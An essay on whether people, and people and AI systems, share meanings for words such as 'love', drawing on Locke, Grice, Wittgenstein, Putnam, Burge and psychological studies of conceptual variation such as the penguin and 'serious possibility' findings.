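# Whether people, and people and AI systems, mean the same thing by words such as "love"

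## What would it be for two people to mean the same thing by a word?

Two people can use the same word and believe they understand each other, yet have different things in mind. If one says "I love you," the other might reasonably ask what that means. The speaker may be leading up to a marriage proposal, expressing a settled fondness, or ending a phone call the way the family always does, and the listener can't find out which from a dictionary. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the seventeenth century about what it would take for two people to mean the same thing by a word, and psychologists have measured how much people differ in what they mean. The question now also has practical importance because people give AI systems instructions in everyday words.

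### Word, concept, conception, reference

Both people know the word "love", which is a sound or a string of letters. A concept is what a person uses to sort things, think about them and apply a word to them. Someone with a concept of love can wonder whether a cousin's marriage has any love left, or decide that what felt like love at sixteen was something else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts describes a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with other concepts in deliberate thought.

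A conception is larger and more personal. It includes everything one person believes about a thing and associates with it, including remembered cases, typical features, theories about causes, images and feelings. If the speaker's parents showed love by mending bicycles and the listener's parents said it aloud every night, they probably have rather different conceptions of love. A word's reference is what it picks out in the world, which for a general word such as "love" is all the cases it applies to.

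Not all researchers use "concept" this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that the word is used both for the representation and for the whole body of information that a person draws on in sorting and reasoning. If a concept is the whole body of information, two people with different beliefs about love have different concepts of it almost by definition, whereas if it is the representation, they may be thinking about the same thing and disagreeing about it.

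"Picking out" needs similar care, because what a person's concept refers to can differ from what the person classifies under it. People make mistakes, and someone who calls a three-week infatuation love may be wrong about the infatuation without giving the word an unusual meaning.

### What the word means and what the speaker means

The listener's question can be about the word (what does "love" cover, the way you use it?) or about the speaker (what are you telling me?). The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory on this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he separated what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, and he thought the speaker's meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives everyday examples. A dinner guest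 who asks whether you can pass the salt is asking you to pass it. When Alice invites Bill to the cinema and he replies that he has to work, she understands that he is not coming, although he has not said so.

On Grice's account, to mean something by an assertion, a speaker must intend the hearer to form a certain belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief because of that recognition. The last two conditions exclude cases like that of Jones, who leaves Smith's handkerchief at the scene of a crime so that the detective will suspect Smith. Jones wants to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective never noticing his intention.

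The analysis has trouble with reminders, where the hearer already holds the belief. "I love you" after thirty years of marriage is presumably such a case, because the speaker plainly means something but is not trying to produce a new belief. The broader notion of intended meaning is what a speaker wants a hearer to understand or do, as distinct from what the words could mean, and it does not depend on the details of the analysis. It includes "do" to cover requests and instructions, where the intended effect is an action by the hearer, as Grice allowed.

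### Locke's picture

The intended meaning still has to reach the listener through words. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke gives a simple account of how this happens in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (2004, in the Project Gutenberg edition). Locke reasoned that people use words as outward signs of their thoughts because those thoughts are hidden from others. In his view, no sound is naturally tied to a particular thought, and a word directly stands only for an idea in the speaker's own mind.

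Locke's example is gold. A child who has noticed only the metal's bright yellow uses the word for that colour, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Another person has noticed that the metal is heavy, a third that it melts, and a fourth that it can be hammered without breaking. All four say "gold", but each can use the word to express only his own idea.

On this picture, communication succeeds when the sound of a word excites in the hearer the same idea that the speaker attaches to it. Otherwise, the two are in effect speaking different languages. This is a demanding test, and people can use it to attack others' claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to George Berkeley* describes how Berkeley, in a dialogue against the freethinkers of his day, had a character use a version of Locke's theory to argue that religious doctrine is nonsense.

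Nobody can check directly whether two people meet the test, because each has access only to their own idea and cannot compare it with the other's. The listener can judge only by what the speaker says and does. Locke thought that people seldom raise the question, and instead assume that they are using a word in its common sense and that everyone else attaches the same idea to it.

Locke wrote that without an explanation, nobody can know for certain what "jealousy" stands for in another person's mind, so his remedy was to ask for one. But the explanation comes in more words. If "I love you" means "I care about you more than about anyone", the listener can wonder what the speaker means by "care". The speaker may also be unable to explain. In *Selections from An Essay concerning Human Understanding, Book 3*, Locke observes that many people who talk readily of wisdom, glory and grace would not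 know what to answer if asked what they meant.

Asking people what they mean by a word is still useful, because it can reveal differences. Locke describes a meeting of physicians who were debating whether any "liquor" passes through the filaments of the nerves. He suggested that they first settle what the word meant, which surprised them, since each thought he understood it perfectly well. They then found that each had a different idea of liquor, that they differed very little about the fluid itself, and that whether to call it liquor was not worth a quarrel. But the discussion could not have proved that they meant the same thing, because two people who give the same definition may understand its terms differently.

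According to the chapter *Philosophy of Language*, early critics of Locke such as John Sergeant objected that the privacy of ideas puts meaning out of public reach, long before Wittgenstein's comparison with a beetle in a box that only its owner can see. The chapter also argues that most philosophers of the period thought words indicate ideas rather than refer to them, meaning that words let a hearer know what is in the speaker's mind. *Philosophy and the Language of the People* emphasizes the social side of Locke's view, in which common usage helps to form the ideas that people then express. The *Essay* offers some support for this reading, since Locke repeats the story that the emperor Augustus, with all his power, admitted that he could not make a new Latin word. A speaker may privately attach any idea to a sound, but others will understand it only if the sound calls up the same idea in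 them.

### Words with nothing to point at

The difficulty is greater for some words than for others. Locke noted that people teach a child "milk" or "dog" by showing the child the thing and repeating the name. With moral words, the child usually learns the sound first and must then work out what it stands for, from other people's explanations or from observation. The child has no pattern in nature to correct the result against. For instance, someone who sees a person pull a trigger cannot see the intention that makes the act murder.

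People can point at what a concrete word names, but an abstract word such as "justice" or "love" has no single object to point at. A couple can point to a kiss, a packed lunch or thirty years of living together, and a sceptic can accept all of these as evidence of love and still doubt that the couple love each other.

People can mean different things even by words as concrete as "gold" and "liquor", both of which Locke used as examples. The advantage of a concrete word is that people can go back and look at the thing together.

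### Four ways to differ

When two people seem to disagree over a word, it helps to know what kind of difference they have, because different kinds need different fixes.

Two people can mean different things by a word because it has more than one dictionary sense. If two friends agree to meet at the bank, one may wait by the river and the other outside the bank that holds her money. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes words like this, whose senses are unrelated, from words whose senses are related, such as "school", which can mean a building or an institution. "Love" looks more like "school", since love of a partner, love of a child and love of a good cheese are related. In either case, one question usually clears up the misunderstanding.

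People can also differ about where a word stops applying. Those who agree that cars and buses are vehicles may disagree about whether a lift is one. The psychologist James Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, reviews evidence that people disagree with each other about unclear cases of words such as "fruit" and "weapon", and also tend to contradict their own earlier answers when asked again. Learning more about lifts would not settle whether a lift is a vehicle, but a ruling might. In 2006, for example, astronomers voted to adopt a new definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto.

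A third possibility is that two people have different conceptions of the same thing. Someone who believes that snakes are slimy can still recognise a snake. On one view, this person has the wrong concept of a snake. On the other, which draws on arguments by philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, the person has the right concept but a false belief about snakes. Whichever view is right, touching a snake should settle whether snakes are slimy.

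Finally, people can value the same thing differently. Two colleagues may agree on every fact about a third and both call her ambitious, one as praise and the other as a complaint. Hampton notes that concepts can carry strong emotional or attitudinal content, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts feelings and evaluations as part of a person's conception. A difference in value is therefore, strictly, one kind of difference in conception, but it deserves separate treatment because the colleagues have no further facts to look up.

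The couple in the opening exchange could be in all of these situations at once. The speaker may mean romantic love while the listener takes the word to mean affection. They may disagree about whether two months of infatuation would count as love. One may believe that love fades with time and the other that it does not, and one may value being in love while the other sees it as a loss of independence. If the listener asks only "What do you mean?", the speaker can't tell which of these differences to address.

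### Three standards for sharing a meaning

Whether the two share a meaning also depends on how much they must have in common to count as sharing one. People who discuss the question tend to have one of three standards in mind, often without saying which.

One standard is *same reference*, which two people meet if a word picks out the same cases for both of them. Two jewellers can meet it for "gold" even if only one of them knows which acids dissolve gold. Locke's child, who would also call the peacock's tail "gold", does not meet it if the child's own usage determines what the child's word refers to. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that most current philosophical theories make reference depend partly on facts outside the thinker, so a person can be badly mistaken about a thing and still refer to it. The standard is hard to apply to "love" because the couple can compare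 verdicts on a few marriages they both know, but not on every case.

A stricter standard is *same conception*, which requires two people to have the same beliefs about the matter and the same associations with it. Locke comes close to this when he requires the same idea in both minds. If the standard is taken literally, hardly any two people can meet it for a word like "love". Locke conceded that one person's idea of a complicated moral matter seldom agrees with another's, and often differs from the idea the same person had the day before. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions a milder version, on which successful communication requires the same reference and some of the same conceptions, namely those relevant to the context.

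The remaining standard is *agreement sufficient for the purpose at hand*. Locke provided its basis by distinguishing the "civil" use of words, for ordinary conversation and business, from the "philosophical" use, which has to convey precise notions and establish general truths. Civil use needs much less exactness. People know what "gold" and "apple" stand for well enough to tell them apart, and a shopper needs little more than that, but a chemist who wants to prove something about all gold needs to use the word more precisely.

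Two people can agree enough for their purposes even if a word doesn't have the same reference for both of them. If they disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, they can still share a shopping list with "fruit" on it, as long as they both buy apples. Having the same reference doesn't guarantee enough agreement, either. Two walkers may identify exactly the same animals as snakes, but if one believes that all snakes are harmless, they don't agree enough to walk safely through long grass together.

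Applying this standard requires naming a purpose, and two people can meet it for one purpose but not for another. When they say "love you" at the end of a phone call, almost any two conceptions of love are close enough. If the same two people are deciding whether to have a child together, they need to agree on specific things, such as what each would give up and for how long, and they may discover only years later that they didn't agree.

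The other party to an exchange can also be a language model, an AI system consisting of a large neural network trained to continue text and usually trained further to follow instructions. A request to it includes the text the user enters and any earlier conversation, attached material and standing instructions the system receives with that text. A user who asks for a "kinder" version of a letter has an intended meaning, just as a speaker does, and the purpose at hand is to produce a letter the user would be willing to send.

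## How much do people differ in what they mean by the same word?

Locke had to make the physicians define "liquor" before they discovered that they meant different things by it. Psychologists can look for such differences without asking for definitions. They ask many people to make the same small judgements about a word, then check which people give similar answers.

### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

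In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half compared ten animals, including the finch, the penguin, the seal and the whale. The other half compared ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Joe Biden. Each participant was given one target. A participant given "finch", for example, saw the other nine animals in all 36 possible pairs and chose the animal in each pair that was more like a finch. Every pair came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

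When a question was repeated, participants gave the same answer 88% of the time, so their disagreements with each other did not come from random clicking. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, and ranged from 33% to 62% depending on the word. Marti and colleagues take the average to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical comparison.

When a question has only two answers, random pairs of people agree at least half the time, however opinion divides. If 70% choose one answer and 30% the other, the chance that two people match is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The 33% figure must therefore measure something other than how often pairs agree, and the contrast between 88% and 50% is only a rough sign that people differ from each other more than from themselves. Sorting people into groups by their whole pattern of answers gives better evidence.

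### Sorting people into groups

Marti and colleagues sorted participants into groups by their answers, using a method that balances simplicity against fit. A single group for everybody is the simplest option but predicts individual answers badly, while a separate group for each participant fits the answers perfectly but is useless as an explanation. Statisticians call the method a Chinese restaurant process, after the picture of customers choosing tables.

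Before the answers are taken into account, each new person's chance of joining a group is proportional to the number of people already in it, and there is a small chance of starting a new group. With nine people already grouped, the tenth starts a new group one time in ten. Large groups therefore tend to grow, and a new group is unlikely unless it explains answers that the existing groups explain poorly.

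People in the same group should give similar but not identical answers, because people also contradict themselves. The researchers set the noise level so that two answers from the same source would match 88% of the time, as participants' own repeated answers did. Suppose that there is only one group, and its ten members have given identical answers to all 36 questions. Under the study's settings, a newcomer who differs from them on six questions more likely belongs in their group, while one who differs on seven more likely belongs in a new one. Participants contradicted themselves on about four questions in 36, so the dividing line in this example is not far above ordinary inconsistency. Two people in different groups may still agree on four fifths of the questions.

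Marti and colleagues call these groups different concepts of a penguin or a finch. I think the groups are closer to different conceptions, because the answers depend on what people believe about penguins and associate with them.

With up to 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The sample will have missed some groups in the wider population, so the researchers estimated the total using a method from ecology. A biologist who has caught several species only once has probably missed others. The basic formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If a sample contains ten groups, including four with one member and two with two, the formula adds 16/4 = 4, for an estimated total of 14. Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues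 concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

They then repeated the exercise with a different method. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions based on the lists, such as whether a finch is smart. The answers produced 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, close to the first result. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. They also split over whether Donald Trump is interesting, though the researchers acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be about the word "interesting".

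### The chance that two people share a concept

The chance that two people picked at random belong to the same group is a more useful figure than the number of groups, because there could be thirty groups even if nearly everyone belonged to one of them. Suppose that people fall into three groups according to what they mean by a word, containing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the population. The chance that both people come from the largest group is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and adding the chances for the other two groups gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the smallest group turned out to be four groups of 0.05 each, there would be six groups instead of three, but the chance that two people share a group would fall only to 0.35.

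In the 2023 study, the chance that two people shared a concept was about 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, gave a figure of around 12% for "penguin", a little below the published range, in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet will have a measurably different concept from our own. This is true for all the politicians, but not for the animals at the top of the range, where most pairs of people share a concept.

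The low figures are more alarming for some differences between the groups than for others. For example, people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy can still identify the same animals as penguins. Susan Gelman, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that something is shared, but that what people attach to a word may be much more idiosyncratic than psychologists had thought.

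The participants didn't seem to know how many people shared their answers. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their estimates rose reliably only for answers that almost everybody gave. Participants who gave a very rare answer therefore usually believed that most people shared it. Still, their guesses tended to be higher where agreement was higher (a rank correlation of 0.45). Carelessness probably doesn't explain the error, because participants made these guesses in between similarity judgements that they answered consistently.

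### "Justice" at the edges

In an earlier study, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (2019), three of the same researchers, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, asked 104 people about either ten words associated with politics, including "justice", "fairness" and "freedom", or ten very common words, including "sun", "friend" and "love". Participants read a short description and chose between two opposites. For example, they were asked whether it is justice or injustice when a murderer is killed, whether it is fair to pay none of your workers because you can't afford to pay them all, and whether dusk is day or night.

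The researchers deliberately chose cases near the edge of each word, where they expected differences. After they excluded inattentive participants, people gave matching answers to reworded versions of the same case 86% of the time. The typical estimate from the clustering was about five concepts per word, for both the political and the common words. Without the preference for fewer groups, the estimate rose by two. Participants again overestimated how many others would agree with them, and their second most frequent guess was that everyone would.

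The cases were deliberately hard, so these results show roughly how much disagreement the words allow, and ordinary uses probably produce less. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have pictured the cases differently. Even if they all pictured the same case, someone who denies that killing a murderer is justice may simply oppose the death penalty. So when two people choose differently between "justice" and "injustice", their answers don't show whether they mean different things by the word or hold different moral views.

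### Do abstract words vary more?

People may differ more over abstract words than over words such as "penguin", but the two clustering studies don't show whether they do. The neuroscientist Kris De Meyer wondered in Scientific American how much worse the problem would be with words such as "inequality" and "fairness". People's concepts of politicians varied more than their concepts of animals, but politicians are no more abstract than animals. The common words in the 2019 study included both abstract words, such as "love" and "good", and concrete ones, such as "sun" and "ceiling".

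In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, Wang and Bi (2021) compared how 20 adults understood 90 Chinese nouns. The nouns ranged from physical objects through social and emotional concepts to logical ones such as "relationship" and "effect", according to *Concept list Wang 2021 90* in Concepticon, an online catalogue of word lists. Wang and Bi used ratings to find how the words related in meaning for each person, and brain scans to find each person's pattern of activity for each word. They then measured how much these patterns differed between people. By both measures, people differed more on the more abstract words.

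Two people may disagree about what a word means because each has a different settled meaning for it, or because neither has a settled meaning. Suppose each resident of a town answers "yes" to a question about justice 70% of the time, more or less at random. Two residents picked at random will give the same answer 58% of the time. The same would be true in a second town where 70% of residents always answered "yes" and 30% always answered "no". To tell the towns apart, a researcher has to ask the same people twice. Residents of the first town will repeat their earlier answer only 58% of the time, while residents of the second always will.

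Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, point out that Wang and Bi did not make this check. Botch and Finn used existing brain scans of 45 people who had each listened to four recorded stories of about seven to fourteen minutes. They selected the most concrete 30% and the most abstract 30% of the nouns, based on other people's ratings of how concrete each word is. They then compared how closely a person's brain activity in one story resembled that person's activity in another with how closely it resembled other people's.

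In 72 of 200 regions of the cortex, people's personal patterns of response were more reliable for concrete nouns than for abstract ones, and no region showed the reverse. On average across regions, Botch and Finn could identify the right person 14% of the time from the response to concrete nouns and 6.4% of the time from the response to abstract ones, compared with 2.2% by guessing. The response to abstract nouns varied between people, but it also varied within one person from story to story. Botch and Finn conclude that the variability comes less from individual differences in meaning than from a general instability.

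Botch and Finn's evidence is about abstract nouns as a class. The four stories did not repeat the same words often enough for a word-by-word comparison, so a person could have steady meanings for "idea" and "plan" and still show an unsteady response to abstract nouns overall. Botch and Finn partly addressed this problem by grouping nouns with related meanings, such as "bread" and "cheese". Within a person, responses to quite different groups of concrete nouns were more alike than responses to the same group of abstract nouns in different stories. This makes it more plausible that a person's meanings for abstract nouns are unstable, but it doesn't test whether one person means the same thing by "justice" on Monday and on Friday.

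In a conference poster of 1 October 2026, *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues found that brain activity was more alike across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. This contradicts the premise that abstract words vary more between people. The researchers used three sets of brain scans, taken while 44, 44 and 23 people rated how familiar they found a total of 806 nouns, and the result held in all three. In a separate analysis of the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions, the correlation between a noun's concreteness and the consistency of the response across people ranged from −0.38 to −0.65. The correlation remained after the researchers allowed for how common and how long the words were and the age at which people learn them.

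Mazurchuk and colleagues suggest that abstract words are grounded in social and emotional experience rather than in sight, sound and touch. People may share as much of that experience as they do experience of tables and dogs. The poster gives less detail than a full paper would, but it covers more people and many more words than Wang and Bi's study.

Brain scans are an indirect way to study meaning, and written language offers a different kind of evidence. Johns (2024), in *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, collected everything that 500 Reddit users had written, between 3.8 and 32.3 million words each. For each user, he built a statistical model that represents a word by the other words that occur around it. The models differed substantially between users. A word's concreteness explained only part of these differences. The range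 of contexts in which the word occurs and the social side of how people use it also explained part. Some of the differences may come from subject matter, since a user who writes mainly about cricket will surround "bat" with different words from one who writes about caves, even if both know both senses.

The conflicting results could all be correct. Two people's brains may respond to "justice" in much the same way, because the word engages social and emotional processing in both, even if the two people disagree about which acts are just. Comparing whole activity patterns might mainly detect this shared response, while ratings might capture more of the details on which people differ. This would reconcile Mazurchuk and colleagues' results with Wang and Bi's ratings, but it would not explain why Wang and Bi's brain scans also showed more disagreement for abstract words. The choice of words, or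 what participants were doing in the scanner, may explain that result.

Context could explain the instability that Botch and Finn found. A plan to rob a bank has less in common with a plan to retire early than one loaf of bread has with another, and a listener following a story has to work out which kind of plan is meant. Someone rating isolated nouns in the scanner, always under the same instruction, doesn't have to do this. A decisive study would have the same people judge the same abstract words on several occasions and in several contexts. So far, the rating evidence somewhat supports the view that abstract words vary more between people than concrete words do, and the brain-scan evidence is divided.

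### From one language to another

Speakers of different languages have usually lived more different lives than speakers of the same language, so comparing languages is another way to see whether experience shapes meaning. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by checking whether the words closest in use to each word matched those closest to its translations. Words for number, quantity and kinship matched best. Three, for example, comes between two and four in every language that counts. A tight system of relations can apparently keep a word's meaning similar across languages even when there is no object to point at.

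Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 learners who had grown up speaking those languages. They built a model from each body of text, placing every word at a point in a space so that words used in similar ways lie close together. They sorted the words into ten bands by concreteness. The more concrete the band, the more similar the distances between its words were across languages, with a correlation of 0.82 for the Wikipedia articles and 0.78 for the essays.

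Thompson and colleagues had found no such effect of concreteness. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies chose and compared words. Thompson's study took words from 21 chosen domains and compared each with its 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis's drew 10,000 words from across the vocabulary and compared every word with every other.

The choice of comparisons matters because the 2023 study's other main result was that languages differ less within a subject area than in how they connect one area with another. For example, words for astronomy cluster together in much the same way across languages, but the distance between that cluster and the words for religion varies more. Such associations persisted when people wrote in a foreign language. Learners of English who shared a native language used English words more similarly to each other than to learners with other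 native languages. This pattern was weaker in high-scoring essays but did not disappear.

Words also had more similar meanings in languages whose speakers live near each other or have similar cultures. So experience probably causes some of the differences, but this finding can't separate the effects of living differently from those of reading different texts.

### A "serious possibility"

People rarely discover such differences in daily life, because they rarely put their words on a common scale. Words for probability are easier to compare, because you can ask anyone who uses one for a number. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates judged that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the office, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning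 Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent's colleagues also disagreed about what the phrase meant. *Words of estimative probability*, a later online chapter, quotes an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in the *Harvard Business Review*, in which Kent questioned members of the Board of National Estimates and heard figures from 20% to 80%. Some of the people responsible for the estimate thought an attack unlikely and others thought it likely, and the phrase had hidden this disagreement from them as well as from their readers.

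The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists the odds that intelligence analysts and policy staff attached to phrases such as "serious possibility" in a survey. Only 49% of the analysts and 55% of the policy staff gave that phrase a figure within ten points of their group's most common answer. For "better than even chance", the shares were 78% and 87%, presumably because "even chance" means 50%. "Unlikely" doesn't refer to a specific number, but about four fifths of each group came within ten points of 20%. A vague word can evidently have a fairly stable meaning among people who use it at work, though finding out which words do requires asking them.

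### Associations or meanings?

Kent's colleagues disagreed about what the phrase told its readers, whereas the penguin studies may measure only associations. A seal may remind one person of penguins, because both live in cold water, and another of whales, because both are mammals. Yet the two people may mean exactly the same thing by "seal" and would point to the same animals. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity depends on which features people compare, but argue that different ratings still indicate some underlying difference. But if that difference did not affect communication, it would be hard to see why it should count as a difference in meaning.

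In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) asked people which of two animals was more like a third, when one matched it in biological kind and the other in habitat or setting. One question was whether a beaver is more like a chimp or a turtle. About two thirds of the participants relied consistently on one type of similarity. In a second experiment, those who sorted animals by kind also tended to sort objects that way, for instance by grouping a train with a motorcycle rather than a platform.

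The correlation between the two tendencies was 0.33, so each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Still, the correlation gives the objection some support. Similarity ratings partly reflect a general habit of comparing things, which a person can have without having an unusual idea of any particular animal.

In the third experiment, a guessing game, one player wrote three cues for a word, such as "Nile", "reptile" and "river" for "crocodile", and another player tried to guess the word from the cues alone. Duan and Lupyan also measured how strongly each player preferred similarity of kind, using words that did not appear in the game. Pairs whose preferences differed more guessed less accurately. Each one-unit increase in difference on the scale of their statistical model reduced the odds of a correct guess by about 12%, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a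 clear reduction to no effect.

The effect appeared only when the researchers measured the preference with objects, not with animals, and it was clear only in pairs with a strong average preference for similarity of kind. Players with that preference were better overall at both giving cues and guessing. Unlike people in a conversation, the partners could not ask each other questions.

Duan and Lupyan's result counters the claim that such differences show up only in questionnaires. It is weaker evidence that the players meant different things by the same words, because the game depends on associations between words. A player who fails to connect "glass", "water" and "flowers" with "vase" may still know what a vase is.

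Asking people which cases a word covers answers the objection more directly. Duan and Lupyan describe a 2000 study in which Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked people, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?", a question from a survey that the US Census Bureau administers. The researchers then asked respondents what they had been thinking of when they answered. About half had counted only puffs they inhaled, and the other half had counted all puffs. A single puff was enough for 54% to count a cigarette as smoked, while 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished. People also differed over whether to include hand-rolled, clove and marijuana cigarettes. Across 37 concepts that the researchers examined this way, an average of only 51% of respondents chose the majority's interpretation.

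These are differences in how people apply a word, and associations alone do not explain them. Philosophers can still argue that the respondents all refer to the same thing and that some are wrong about what it includes. The survey's designers have a more immediate problem. Two people who have each taken one puff from a hundred cigarettes may answer differently, and the survey will then treat them as having different histories, with only one of them getting the detailed questions about smoking.

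## Do different ideas of a thing make for different meanings?

The people who counted their cigarettes differently had different ideas of what it takes to smoke one. Whether they also meant different things by the question depends on what gives words their meaning. Locke thought it was the speaker's own ideas, which implies that people with different ideas mean different things. Some of the best-known arguments in twentieth-century philosophy are against this view. Their examples are pain, water, arthritis, rabbits and addition, so their implications for "love" are not obvious.

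### The beetle in the box

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a community in which everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". People can look only into their own boxes, and each claims to know what a beetle is from looking there. Each box might hold something different, its contents might keep changing, or it might be empty. Wittgenstein argued that if these people still have a use for the word "beetle", they do not use it to name the thing in the box.

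He meant the story to apply to words such as "pain". Suppose "pain" gets its meaning by naming an item that only the sufferer can inspect. The item could then differ from person to person, or be missing altogether, without changing how people use the word. But people teach the word to children, correct mistakes in its use and understand each other's complaints, so the private item contributes nothing to the meaning they share.

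This argument does not deny that people feel pain. When an imagined opponent accuses Wittgenstein of treating the sensation as nothing, he replies that it is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He objects to the idea that the word "pain" works like a label on a jar. Scholars disagree about what else he believed. The Hintikkas read him as accepting that there are private sensations, but *Philosophical Investigations 293*, an essay on the passage, disputes this reading.

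Wittgenstein's example of a diarist challenges a defence that might be made of Locke, that each of us at least knows what we mean by our own words. The diarist writes "S" whenever she has a certain sensation, and can define "S" only by attending to the sensation as she writes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, when she writes "S" again, she may mean whatever sort of sensation she is having now. Then she can't be wrong, because anything she felt would count as S, and so what she writes doesn't state a fact. Or she may mean the sensation she named before. But then the naming must already have given "S" a meaning for her to remember, and it is unclear how attending to a sensation while making a mark could do that. *Private Language* also says that every reading of the argument, including its own, is controversial.

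If the argument works, two people who say "I love you" can mean the same thing without having the same inner feeling. "Love" is in some ways a better example for Wittgenstein than "pain". He asked whether anyone could feel ardent love for one second, no matter what came before or after. A stab of pain can be that brief, but a feeling seems to count as love only as part of a longer history. He also discussed someone who wonders, "Do I really love her, or am I only pretending to myself?" This person calls up memories, imagines situations and considers how they would feel in them. Nobody does this to find out whether they have a toothache, but even the lover can't tell whether they are in love just by examining a present feeling.

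Still, feelings seem to matter to what "love" is about. Suppose a husband cooks, remembers anniversaries and sits by his wife's hospital bed, all from duty and without any tenderness. If she found out, she might well conclude that he had never loved her. This looks like evidence that the word is about the feeling, and that behaviour like his is only a sign of it.

Wittgenstein could accept her conclusion. She eventually found out about his lack of tenderness, so it must have shown in something he said, wrote or failed to do, unlike the beetle, which nobody else could ever see. The beetle argument makes a difference irrelevant to what people mean only if it would never show in anything they say or do. It therefore doesn't apply to the differences that Marti and colleagues measured, which participants expressed by answering questions. Nor does it apply when one partner thinks love includes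 jealousy and the other doesn't, because they can discover that difference.

### Water, elms and gold

Another objection starts from the things people talk about. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argued that traditional theories assume both that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that the meaning determines what the word refers to. Together, these assumptions imply that two people in the same psychological state must use the word to refer to the same things, and Putnam offered a counterexample to this.

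Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different substance, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings, including the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ.

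Putnam argues that even in 1750 the word did not refer to both liquids, because of how people explain such words. Someone points to a glass and says, "This is water." The word then applies to anything that is the same liquid as the contents of the glass, provided that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people call water. This condition allows for mistakes, such as pointing to a glass of gin. Finding out whether another sample is the same liquid may take decades of research. If Oscar had called a sample of XYZ "water", he would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

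In Twin Earth, people with the same ideas refer to different things. For a couple with different ideas of love, the argument has to show the reverse, that people with different ideas can refer to the same thing. Putnam argued for this with a more ordinary example. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two (his conceptions, in the terms used here) were exactly the same. He still referred to elms when he said "elm", because other people in his community could tell the trees apart.

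Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold rings can't test for gold, and they don't need to, as long as they can rely on someone who can. He compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use alone. A ring's wearer and a metallurgist have very different conceptions of gold but refer to the same metal. By the same reasoning, all the groups that Marti and colleagues found for "penguin" refer to penguins.

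Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that a community also helps to determine what its members think. He described a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

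Burge then imagined the same man in a different community. His body, experiences and behaviour are unchanged, but doctors and dictionary writers there also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. When this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is not making the same mistake. Burge concluded that he doesn't have the same belief either, since nobody in his community uses the word to mean arthritis. So what a person believes can depend on how other people use a word, even when everything inside the person stays the same. In the actual community, the patient and his doctor are both thinking about arthritis, though they have different conceptions of it.

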